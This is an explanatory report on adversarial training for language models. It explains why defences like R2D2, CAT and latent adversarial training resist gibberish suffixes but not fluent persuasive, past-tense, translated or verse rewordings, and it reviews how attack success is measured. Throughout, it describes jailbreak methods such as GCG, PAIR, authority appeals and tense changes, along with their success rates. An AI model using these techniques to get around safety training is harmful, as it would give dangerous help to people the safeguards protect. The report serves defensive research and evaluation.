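# Why adversarial training on perturbed inputs protects language models less well against persuasive and culturally framed attacks

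## Perturbation attacks and content-level attacks

In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a machine-learning model fail, then train the model to behave correctly on them. Researchers first developed the method for image classifiers, whose answers can change after slight changes to the pixels. They have since applied it to large language models, mainly to stop people from extracting dangerous help. After such training, a model may resist strings of machine-generated gibberish but still comply with a fluent request that supplies a reason or a setting.

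### How a language model comes to refuse

A language model is a program that computes, for any text, how probable each possible next token is. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write this as p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ), the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it. To answer a question, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. It represents each token as an embedding, a long list of numbers, and does all further calculation on those numbers. An ordinary user can only choose tokens, but someone who has the model's files can also change the embeddings directly, to values that match no token.

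Language models learn from text that contains a good deal of harmful material, so developers add safety training, which teaches the model to answer harmless requests and refuse harmful ones. A refusal is made of tokens like any other answer, and safety training makes it likely but not certain. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model, and used a second language model to score the answers. The second model found no harmful answers when they made each request once, but when they made each request 100 times, it found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests.

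A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer its safety training taught it to withhold. What counts as success is partly a matter of definition. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of attacks and defenses, counts an attack as successful if the model does the harmful thing or clearly tries to. Malicious code with bugs therefore counts, but a vague sentence or a general discussion of the subject does not.

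### One request in five forms

Suppose someone directly asks a model for instructions on how to carry out an act that would injure other people. The aim is explicit and expressed in the sort of words that safety training covers, and a well-trained model usually refuses.

The second form keeps the same sentence and adds a string of tokens after it that means nothing to a human reader. A computer search chose those tokens because they make the model more likely to begin its answer with an agreeing phrase. They change the model's numerical input but not the request, the asker or the purpose.

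Character noise swaps letters and capitalizes some in the middle of words without changing what the sentence means. A person can read past these changes, but the model receives different tokens because a misspelled word breaks into different pieces.

In the fourth form, the attacker rewrites the request so that an expert or official body seems to endorse it. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a classification of jailbreaks, describes prompts that cite real or fabricated authorities to make an unsafe request look legitimate. Every word may differ from the plain version, but the rewritten prompt uses ordinary spelling and grammar, seeks the same information, and adds a reason to comply.

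The fifth form sets the request in another country. The request mentions that country's ministries or courts, assumes its laws and customs, and may be written in its language. The harmful aim can stay the same, but the correct answer sometimes changes because different laws and norms apply.

### What does the work

The second and third forms are perturbation attacks, which alter the characters, tokens or embeddings of an input without giving the model a new reason to comply. The fourth and fifth are content-level attacks, fluent requests that rely on their meaning, framing or setting to get the model to comply. A rough test is whether a copy editor could remove the attack without changing what the input means. Deleting the gibberish and correcting the spelling would restore the plain request, but the editor would find nothing to correct in the appeal to authority.

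The table places the main attacks on this line, starting from those that work through form alone.

| Attack | What it does to the request | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) | Leaves the request intact and uses the model's gradients to build a mostly meaningless suffix | Perturbation |
| Random character changes | Scrambles spelling or capitals, often over many tries | Perturbation |
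| Direct translation | Puts the same request into another language | Borderline |
| Past-tense rewording | Turns a request for instructions into a question about how people once did it | Content-level, with little added |
| AutoDAN | Breeds readable variants of human-written jailbreaks by genetic search | Content-level, tuned by machine |
| Fixed human-written templates | Drop any request into the same ready-made role or story | Content-level |
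| Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) | Has a second language model rewrite the request until the target complies | Content-level |
| Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) | Does the same along several branches and discards the weak ones | Content-level |
| Persuasive adversarial prompts (PAP) | Rewords the request with a persuasion technique from social science | Content-level |

Translation is hard to classify. It replaces every token and adds no reason to comply, which suggests a perturbation, but the result is fluent text that needs no correction. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, which introduced PAP, group it with ciphers as a "side-channel" method. It is best treated separately from both GCG and cultural adaptation, which changes the institutions, laws and norms in a request as well as its language. Past-tense rewording also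 adds no argument, but it changes the framing by making a demand for instructions look like curiosity about history.

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) mixes the two kinds of attack in another way. It starts from a jailbreak that a person wrote, has a language model produce variants, and then recombines sentences and swaps near-synonyms. It scores each candidate as GCG does, by how probable it makes a reply that opens by agreeing. This numerical search produces readable text that keeps the framing of the human original. Judged by what makes the attack succeed, AutoDAN belongs on the content side, close to the boundary.

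Researchers do not agree on these labels. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) distinguished token-level jailbreaks, such as GCG, from prompt-level jailbreaks, which are meaningful to a human reader and include their own method, PAIR. They gave PAIR's attacking model three approaches, two of which, logical appeal and authority endorsement, are also techniques in the PAP catalogue. *MIXAT* (2025), whose training method later sections examine, keeps this division, with PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN and PAP as prompt-level attacks and GCG as token-level, and puts attacks on embeddings in a third class. Zeng and colleagues instead sort attacks by technique, and put GCG, genetic search and PAIR under "optimization".

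*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), an August 2026 audit of defenses that filter or alter a model's input, divides attacks differently. It groups PAIR and AutoDAN with GCG as token-level attacks, on the grounds that all three produce statistically odd strings, often with the harmful part packed into a short suffix. This describes GCG well, and the audit cites a finding that nearly 90% of GCG strings have a perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model) above 1,000. The description fits the other two badly, because Liu and colleagues designed AutoDAN to get past perplexity filters and PAIR writes ordinary prose. Much of what PAIR produces seems to meet the audit's own definition of a "semantic" jailbreak, which is fluent text of normal perplexity with no short passage whose removal would make the attack fail. The audit appears to group attacks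 more by how they are made (by an automated search) than by what makes them succeed.

Mazeika and colleagues use "perturbation" more narrowly, only for bounded changes that preserve meaning. They count GCG as automated red teaming because its search may end in any text. The rest of this report uses the terms as the table defines them, so GCG is a perturbation attack, and PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN and PAP are content-level attacks, even where a paper classifies them differently.

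### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading because the rate usually counts requests, not individual attacks. This leaves open how to count repeated attempts. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists three conventions: average over the attempts, count a request as a success if any attempt succeeds, or count it as a success if any of several variants of the attack succeeds.

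The number of attempts allowed greatly affects the measured success rate. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that at p = 1%, 90 attempts raise that chance to about 60%. Chao and colleagues also allowed PAIR up to 90 queries per request, but PAIR's attempts build on one another, so the formula does not strictly apply. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published comparison in which a method that only varies the model's sampling settings scored 89% and GCG scored 31%, because the first method had 392 answers per request to choose from and GCG had only one.

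The any-attack success rate is the share of requests for which at least one attack in a test suite succeeds. It approximates the success rate of an adversary who tries every available attack. In the *MIXAT* tests on Llama 3 8B without added defenses, single attacks succeeded on between 22.5% and 82.5% of requests, and the any-attack rate was 90%. The test used 40 requests, so each accounts for 2.5 percentage points. Adding an attack to the suite cannot lower the any-attack rate, so rates from large and small suites are not directly comparable.

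Attack tests also need a judge to decide which answers are harmful. This may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or a language model with written instructions. Chao and colleagues checked six automated judges against the majority vote of three experts on 100 answers. GPT-4's verdicts matched the majority most often, 88% of the time, but it flagged 16% of the answers that the experts had passed. Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, wrongly flagged only 7% but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. The team chose Llama Guard because they preferred missed jailbreaks to false alarms, so their published success rates for PAIR are probably too low. Zeng and colleagues counted an answer as a success only if it got the top mark on a five-point scale of harmfulness, but they gave the attack ten trials.

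Translation attacks show most clearly how far judges can diverge. Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and tested three models. Counting every answer without a refusal phrase as a success gave an ASR of 96.0%. A trained classifier gave 62.7%, and a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were gave 2.7%. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses nor helps. Which judge is stricter also depends on the attack. For a fixed science-fiction template, the classifier found no successes, while the language-model judge gave a rate of 37.3%.

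These errors can distort comparisons between perturbation and content-level attacks. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of harmful answers the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge wrongly flags more harmless answers from the first model and misses more harmful answers from the second. They suspect that judge errors also differ between attacks, because gibberish suffixes may produce more confused answers, which judges then mistake for harmful ones. If so, some studies overstate the success of perturbation attacks relative to persuasive ones.

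Smaller settings also affect ASR. Mazeika and colleagues found that the permitted answer length alone could shift it by up to 30% when the judge matched phrases. Earlier papers had used different lengths, and the same survey found at least nine different evaluation set-ups. HarmBench fixes the length at 512 tokens, while the PAIR experiments used a limit of 150. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the chat format and the choice of attacking model also affect the result. A gap between two defenses is evidence about the defenses when both are tested with the same requests, judge, answer length and number of attempts, but a gap between results from two papers may come entirely from the set-up.

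## How adversarial training works and which inputs it searches

In adversarial training, the developer decides in advance which alterations the search for failures may try, so the model never trains on attacks that require other alterations.

### The min-max objective

In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues described a quick way to fool an image classifier. For each pixel, the attacker works out whether a higher or a lower value would increase the classifier's error, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the damaging direction. Developers began adding such images, with their correct labels, to the training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the idea a general form:

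min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. δ is a change to the image, and the perturbation set S contains the changes the attacker may make. The loss L is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability, and E averages over the training images. The inner part (max) is an attack that searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer part (min) is ordinary training on the worst inputs the attack has found.

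Goodfellow's single step roughly approximates the inner search. Mądry and colleagues took many smaller steps and, whenever a step led outside S, moved the image back to the nearest allowed point. Training repeats this procedure, called projected gradient descent, on each batch of images because a change that fooled the model before an update may not fool it afterward.

If the loss stays low even for the worst change in S, no change in S can fool the classifier, though changes outside S still might. This guarantee depends on the search finding the worst change. To check that it does, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together with no extreme outliers, which suggests that the search rarely misses a much worse change.

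The formula also assumes that the correct label y stays the same for every change in S, which is reasonable only if no allowed change alters what the picture shows. Mądry and colleagues therefore chose S to capture visual similarity. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after every pixel has changed slightly. If S also contained changes that turned the cat into a dog, training would teach the model to call some dogs cats.

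### Searching over text

Text makes the inner search harder because a word, unlike a pixel's brightness, can't be changed by a tiny amount. An attacker can swap words for near-synonyms, but the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with sentence length. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) point out in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* that a sentence of m words with n substitutes for each has (n + 1)^m versions. A sentence of twenty words with ten substitutes for each has about 7 × 10²⁰ versions.

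The alternative is to keep the words and shift their embeddings, which can move by any amount in any direction, as pixels can. Altinisik and colleagues compared the two approaches on classifiers that judge whether a review is favorable. Training on altered text gave better resistance to attacks, while training on altered embeddings did more for accuracy on ordinary new text. Developers of chat models faced the same choice, but these models don't pick from a fixed list of labels, so the developers first had to replace the label with something else.

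### From labels to refusals

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) describes the change as a move from "label invariance" to "output safety". Label invariance means that a classifier should keep its answer when the input changes a little, while output safety means that a chat model should not produce harmful content, whatever the prompt. Mazeika and colleagues similarly distinguish training against perturbations, which makes a network's response smoother, from training against jailbreaks, which restricts what the network may output.

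In practice, adversarial training still partly assumes that altering a request doesn't change the right answer. Each training example pairs a harmful request with a refusal, and training treats that refusal as the correct answer for every altered version the search finds. The refusal is still correct when the search only adds gibberish after the request, but putting the request in a new setting can change the right answer.

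The inner search changes too. An attack on a classifier usually just pushes it away from the correct label. An attack on a chat model has a target: it looks for the input that makes one particular harmful reply, often only its agreeable opening, as probable as possible. The outer step then lowers the sum of three losses. In R2D2, the method of Mazeika and colleagues, they are:

- the away loss, −log(1 − f(t | x)), which is high when the harmful target t is probable;
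- the toward loss, −log f(r | x), which is high when the refusal r is improbable;
- the utility loss, which is the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations.

Here x is the altered request and f(t | x) is the probability that the model gives to t as a reply to it.

Suppose the search has found a suffix after which the harmful target has a probability of 0.8 and the refusal 0.1. With natural logarithms, the away loss is −ln(0.2) = 1.61 and the toward loss is −ln(0.1) = 2.30, or 3.91 together. The update changes the model's parameters to lower this sum. One update changes the probabilities only a little, but suppose that after enough updates the target has a probability of 0.05 and the refusal 0.9 for the same input. The losses are then −ln(0.95) = 0.05 and −ln(0.9) = 0.11. The loss that GCG minimizes, −ln f(t | x), has meanwhile risen from 0.22 to 3.00. The old suffix no longer works,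 and the next search has to find a different one.

Without the utility loss, a model could satisfy the first two losses by refusing everything. The utility loss is computed on unaltered harmless conversations, so it rises when the model refuses them.

Later methods keep the three parts but change the formulas. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) minimizes log f(t | x) instead of R2D2's away loss. R2D2's version levels off near zero once the harmful target is improbable. The logarithm falls without limit, from −3.00 at a probability of 0.05 to −5.30 at 0.005 and beyond, so training could keep lowering the total loss by making an improbable answer even less probable. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added cut-offs to keep training from over-optimizing either the away or the toward loss. They had also tried R2D2's version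 with their own method, but it never produced a model that was both robust and of some use.

### R2D2: a pool of suffixes

R2D2 stands for Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense. It searches for inputs with GCG, which Mazeika and colleagues chose because they found it the most effective attack on robust models such as Llama 2. A full GCG run against a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 20 minutes per test case on an A100, a data-center graphics processor (GPU). Running GCG from scratch at every training step would be too slow, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 partly optimized attacks and continues improving them as the model changes.

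Each training step draws eight test cases at random from the pool. GCG improves each case for five steps against the current model. The method then computes the away and toward losses on the improved cases and the utility loss on UltraChat, a collection of harmless conversations, and updates the model. The improved cases stay in the pool for later draws. Every 50 updates, the method resets a fifth of the pool to keep the suffixes varied.

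R2D2 draws 4,000 test cases over the 500 steps that Mazeika and colleagues report. Finding them all from scratch, at 20 minutes each, would take more than 1,300 GPU-hours, while the training took 128 GPU-hours (16 hours on eight GPUs).

For a request x, GCG searches the set

{ x followed by s, where s is any sequence of m tokens }

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a 20-token suffix, the set has about 10⁹⁰ members, all of which begin with the original request, word for word. Some suffixes are fluent, since twenty tokens are enough for a short sentence containing a reason. But GCG's objective doesn't reward fluency, and readable suffixes are a tiny fraction of the total, so the search almost always ends in gibberish. The inputs used in training therefore depend on how the search moves through the set as well as on what the set contains.

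### CAT: moving the embeddings

Continuous adversarial training (CAT), the method of Xhonneux and colleagues, keeps the request and adds no tokens. It shifts the embeddings instead. If a request consists of the tokens v₁ to vₙ, with embeddings E(v₁) to E(vₙ), the set is

{ E(v₁) + δ₁, …, E(vₙ) + δₙ, where no δᵢ is longer than ε }

Each token's embedding gets its own shift, which can be no larger than the radius ε. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε to between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding, depending on the model.

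The search starts with the embeddings of a harmful request and computes the gradient, which gives the direction to change each number to make the harmful reply more probable. It moves all the numbers a small step in those directions and repeats this ten times. The method then trains the model on the shifted embeddings to make the harmful reply less probable and a fixed one-sentence refusal more probable, and adds the utility loss on UltraChat conversations.

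The robustness gains here depend on the inner search. When Xhonneux and colleagues used CAPO to fine-tune a small model, Gemma, without any attack, it became no more robust. CAPO is a variant of their method that compares the model with its original version and so needs no utility data. A single large search step, much like Goodfellow's for images, gave about as much robustness as ten small ones.

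*MIXAT* notes that most of the shifted embeddings match no real text. Training on them therefore relies on the assumption that a model that refuses under these artificial conditions will also refuse when an attacker types real tokens.

### LAT: moving the activations

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. Between layers, it holds a list of numbers for each token, its activations, and each layer adds to them. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs these lists, after the model has already done part of its processing. In the version of Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, the objective is Mądry's formula with the change moved inward. If f is the part of the model below the chosen layer and g the part above it, the attack perturbs f(x) instead of x:

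min over θ of the sum of [ max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ], where δ is no longer than ε

Casper and colleagues argue for looking for failures in a model's activations because the space of possible inputs is too vast to search, while activations describe an input more compactly and abstractly. An activation state that leads to harmful output may therefore be easier to find than a text that does. They do not expect real attackers to alter the activations directly. Some activation states correspond to no real input, which they count as an advantage because the search can then reach failures that the developers have no example of.

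Their attack was untargeted and only raised the loss on the correct output. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a targeted attack instead. Each training example contains a harmful request, a harmful reply and a refusal. As the model processes the request, the search shifts the activations at four layers spread through the network, with a separate limit on the size of the shift at each layer. It adjusts the shifts to make the harmful reply more probable and the refusal less probable. The method then updates the model to do the reverse with the shifts still in place. A further loss on harmless requests, computed without shifts, preserves ordinary behavior. To protect against jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues also perturbed the embeddings.

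They perturb only the positions that belong to the request, not those of the reply. For a request of n tokens, with hᵢ as the activations of token i at a given layer, the set at that layer is

{ h₁ + δ₁, …, hₙ + δₙ, where the shifts together are no longer than ε }

The table compares the three sets.

| Method | What the search changes | What stays fixed | Positions in the altered input |
|---|---|---|---|
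| R2D2 | The m tokens after the request | Every word of the request | n + m |
| CAT | The embedding of each token in the request | The number of tokens | n |
| LAT | The activations of each token in the request, at chosen layers | The request and the number of tokens | n |

### What the search costs

The field moved from token perturbations to continuous ones mainly to reduce computation. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,565 forward passes through the model (which compute an output) and 5 backward passes (which compute gradients) for R2D2 to produce one altered input. CAT uses 10 of each, less than a hundredth of R2D2's total. They timed one update of a 7-billion-parameter model on a single A100 at 1,568 seconds for R2D2 and 3.2 seconds for CAT.

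Estimates of the saving over a whole training run vary widely. Xhonneux and colleagues report a 299-fold saving, but that figure matches their totals for CAPO, and their totals for CAT imply about 700-fold. Sheshadri and colleagues also report that LAT needs over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2, but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. Counting passes overstates the time saved because a GPU can run many of them in parallel.

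The sources also differ on how long R2D2 trains. Mazeika and colleagues report 500 steps, while the papers on CAT and MixAT list 2,000. At 1,568 seconds per update, 2,000 steps would take about 870 GPU-hours and 500 steps about 220. Neither matches the reported 128 GPU-hours, but the estimate for 500 steps is much closer. If 500 is correct, comparisons that assume 2,000 steps overstate the compute R2D2 needs by a factor of about four.

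*MIXAT* gives the most practical comparison because it estimates the cost of renting the hardware. Training Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, costs $192 with R2D2, $20 with CAT and about $8 with LAT. The R2D2 figure is based on the reported training time, so the dispute over steps does not affect it. The roughly tenfold gap between R2D2 and CAT is much smaller than the pass counts suggest, but it matters to academic groups that train dozens of variants. Costs also rise roughly in proportion to model size.

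The preference for continuous methods has lasted. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (May 2026) still describes adversarial training with token-level attacks as often impractical because it takes so much compute. Its method gives difficult examples more weight in the training loss and leaves the continuous search unchanged.

### Ten tokens cannot become a hundred words

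Whatever radius CAT uses, it searches only inputs with the same number of tokens as the original request. For a ten-token request and a model whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers each, the search shifts ten embeddings, or 40,960 numbers in all, and every input it produces has exactly ten positions. If an attacker rewrites the same request as a hundred words of persuasive prose, the result has perhaps 130 tokens and as many positions, so no increase in the radius would bring it into the set that CAT searches.

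Enlarging the radius covers more of the ten-position space without adding any positions. In their own experiments with CAT, Hu and colleagues set the radius to infinity and limit the attack only by its number of steps. The set then contains every possible ten-token text, including harmless requests, but no text of eleven tokens. LAT has the same limit because it shifts the activations of the existing ten tokens.

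R2D2 does add positions, but a persuasive rewording usually lies outside its set too, because every input in the set starts with the original request intact and a rewording replaces those words. An attack that kept the request and put a long argument after it would be closer to the set, but the argument would have to fit within the suffix's fixed length. Even then, GCG would be very unlikely to find it.

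So when any of these methods protects a model against a persuasive rewording, what the model learned on the altered inputs must have generalized to a different kind of input. For example, CAT makes models more resistant to GCG, even though a request with a GCG suffix has more positions than the request alone and so also lies outside CAT's set. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks outside the set, but they may still fail.

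Two theoretical papers help explain how protection can extend beyond the set. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) examines why training on shifted embeddings should help against attacks made of tokens. It analyzes linear transformers, a much simplified version of real language models, and proves an upper bound on their error under attack that falls as the radius used in training grows. In this simplified setting, training against larger embedding shifts therefore improves resistance to attacks on the input itself.

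Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, studied suffix length. Their bound, also for linear transformers, depends on √M_test / M_train, where M_test is the length of the attack suffix and M_train is the length used in training. Doubling the training length halves this ratio, while doubling the attack length raises it by only about 41%, so training on short suffixes should help against much longer ones. They then trained five real models against GCG. Training with 20-token suffixes cut the success rate of attacks with suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment.

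A 120-token suffix and a persuasive paragraph of the same length are both outside the training set, so length alone cannot explain why protection fails to spread. But the longer suffix only adds more of the same kind of text after the request, which keeps its original wording, and it gives the model no reason to comply. A persuasive paragraph rewords the request and offers such a reason, and neither theory accounts for these differences.

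## Why protection does not spread to new wording

According to Hu and colleagues, models remain weak against reworded requests because the training requests cover too little of natural language, even though current methods search thoroughly for the worst change to each one.

### Two sources of error

Their argument starts from the robust loss ℓ(x, y), which is the loss on a request x under the worst change that the perturbation set allows. The population robust risk is the average of this loss over everything people might write:

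R_pop = E over (x, y) drawn from q of ℓ(x, y)

Here q is the true distribution of language, meaning how often each pair of prompt and response occurs. Nobody can compute this average. Developers therefore minimize the empirical robust risk, which is the average over a finite training set D:

R_emp = E over (x, y) drawn from D of ℓ(x, y)

Training can then fail in two ways. If the inner search misses the worst change to a request, the model trains on an attack that is too weak. Hu and colleagues call this the adversarial optimization error. If D leaves out whole kinds of request, the model never trains near them, however good the search is. They call this the data distribution approximation error, shortened here to "coverage error".

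Suppose that a fifth of all harmful requests are blunt demands, the rest are worded differently, and D contains only blunt demands. After training, the model has a robust loss of 0.1 on blunt demands and 3.0 on the others. The empirical risk is 0.1, but the population risk is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 3.0 = 2.42. A stronger search around the blunt demands might show that the loss on them is higher than 0.1, but it would not reveal the loss of 3.0 on the other requests, because it starts only from blunt demands.

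R2D2, CAT and LAT differ mainly in the inner search, so choosing one over another does little to improve coverage. Hu and colleagues argue that coverage is hard to get because natural language is too varied for a small data set to represent, and because learning to resist attacks takes more examples than learning to answer ordinary inputs correctly.

### Model-specific and data-specific prompts

The same distinction applies to attacks. Hu and colleagues call a prompt data-specific if it is likely to lead to a harmful response under the distribution of language itself. Developers train different models on much the same text, so a prompt of this kind should work on many of them. A model-specific prompt is unlikely to lead to harmful text in general but works on one model because of peculiarities in its parameters. If q̃(x) is the probability of prompt x among all prompts that go with harmful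 responses, and p̃₁(x) and p̃₂(x) are the same probability according to two models, then:

- for a data-specific prompt, q̃(x) is high and q̃(x) ≈ p̃₁(x) ≈ p̃₂(x);
- for a model-specific prompt, q̃(x) < p̃₁(x), and usually p̃₁(x) is much larger than p̃₂(x).

Since nobody can measure q̃, Hu and colleagues rely on transfer, an attack's success on models other than the one it was made for. They built attacks against Llama 3 8B and tried them on five other models. Some of the prompts came from a diffusion language model, which can fill in a missing prompt to suit a given response. These prompts succeeded far more often on the other models than GCG suffixes or Best-of-N, an attack that tries many random character changes. However, two of the five targets were hardened versions of Llama 3 8B, so only the other three can be used to test whether a prompt transfers to a separately developed model.

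### Past-tense requests

Hu and colleagues' leading example of a data-specific weakness is the past tense, although their main attack suite does not include it. The evidence comes from Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, who took 100 harmful requests and had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn each into a question about how people did the thing in the past. They allowed 20 rewordings per request and counted a success if any of them got a harmful answer. They then repeated the test with the future tense. With GPT-4 as judge, the success rates were:

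| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

Repeated attempts explain only part of the rise, since a single past-tense rewording worked for 57% of requests on GPT-4o. The choice of judge also affects the measured success rate of past-tense rewording, which for R2D2 is 56% instead of 98% when Llama 3 70B is the judge.

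R2D2 is the only model in the table with adversarial training against GCG, and it did worst in every column. That training did not protect it against a change of tense. It is harder to tell whether the training helped at all, because the study did not test Zephyr, the model R2D2 was made from, which did not have the adversarial training.

With GPT-4 as the judge, the future tense worked less well than the past tense on every model, so unfamiliar grammar cannot be the whole cause. The tenses barely differed for R2D2, though, and with Llama 3 as the judge the future tense did better on that model (65% against 56%). Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that refusal training may contain more requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models may treat questions about history as more innocent. The first explanation concerns what the training data covers, while the second concerns how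 models interpret the framing.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested the coverage explanation directly. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and evaluated it on the other 50. They varied the proportion of ordinary conversations in the fine-tuning data and measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about similar subjects.

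| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense success rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Training on a few hundred examples removed the weakness, even for requests that were not in the training data. GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore had the capacity to refuse past-tense requests but had lacked examples of them. However, the smallest share of examples that brought the success rate to zero also made the model refuse more than a fifth of the borderline harmless requests. The over-refusal test did not focus on harmless questions about the past, so it does not rule out that the model partly learned to refuse requests because of their tense. The experiment also did not test whether the new refusals extended to the future tense or to any other rewording.

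Results from the same study complicate the distinction between model-specific and data-specific attacks. GCG suffixes built on another model, Vicuna, succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% of requests to GPT-4o. Past-tense rewording, scored by the same judge, succeeded on 47% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% for GPT-4o. The supposedly model-specific attack therefore worked as well as rewording on the older model. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspect that developers patch known attacks in later models. If so, poor transfer may show only that the target's developer had trained against the attack.

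Most of the models in this study are now old, and the closest retest has a different design. *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) tested past-tense rewording on three image generators and reports success rates of 83% for Gemini's Nano Banana Pro, 67% for GPT-Image-2 and 100% for Stable Diffusion XL. The attack runs over several turns and strengthens the historical framing after a refusal. A single rewording without this adaptation succeeded about 34% of the time on average. The weakness evidently persists in models released since 2024, but these figures cannot show whether it has grown or shrunk in chat models.

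### Related questions

A change of tense is one narrow kind of rewording. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) explored a wider range of prompts related to a request. They used two methods to produce about 1,000 variants of each of 100 harmful requests. One method paraphrased the request. In the other, a model without safety training answered the request, and GPT-4o then wrote questions which that text would answer. Neither method told the model writing the variants to get past a safeguard or used feedback from the target model.

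On GPT-4, at least one paraphrase succeeded for 41% of requests and at least one answer-derived question for 82%, counting only prompts that succeeded in at least three of four tries. For Gemma 2 27B, the figures were 36% and 82%. In a separate test, GPT-4o refused all 100 original requests when asked once, and repeating each request 100 times succeeded for only 3% of them. Answer-derived questions succeeded for 89%.

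These numbers make safety training look weaker than it is. On average, GPT-4o withstood all but about 36 of the 1,000 answer-derived questions per request. The attack success rate is 89% if one successful question is enough to count a request as broken, 68% if ten are required, and 8% if 100 are required. The one-question threshold is also sensitive to judge errors, because a single false alarm among 1,000 answers meets it. In *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts*, a talk on the work, Addepalli concludes that safety training "does generalize partly, but not completely."

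Two findings support the coverage explanation. Attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded less often when the new question was closer in meaning to the original, so protection seems to weaken as the meaning changes. The older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Mistral models, also differed from the newer ones. They often answered the original requests, and plain paraphrases produced more successes per request on them than answer-derived questions did. Addepalli and colleagues suspect that the newer models were trained on the original requests, which appear in a public benchmark. If so, training protected those models against the original requests and many close rewordings, but less against questions further from them in meaning.

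### Verse

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) tested a change of style on much newer models. A language model turned 1,200 harmful prompts from a standard safety benchmark into verse, and 25 models from nine providers received the plain and verse versions of each prompt once. A majority of three judge models decided whether each answer was harmful, and people checked a sample. The share of harmful answers rose from 8.08% for the plain prompts to 43.07% for the verse.

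The increase varied widely between providers. The rate rose from 9.90% to 72.04% for DeepSeek's models and from 8.86% to 65.76% for Google's, but only from 1.76% to 8.71% for OpenAI's and from 2.11% to 5.24% for Anthropic's. On Claude Haiku 4.5 it fell from 2.27% to 0.60%. Something in the better providers' training or default safety settings therefore prevents most of the weakness to verse, which is not inherent to language models.

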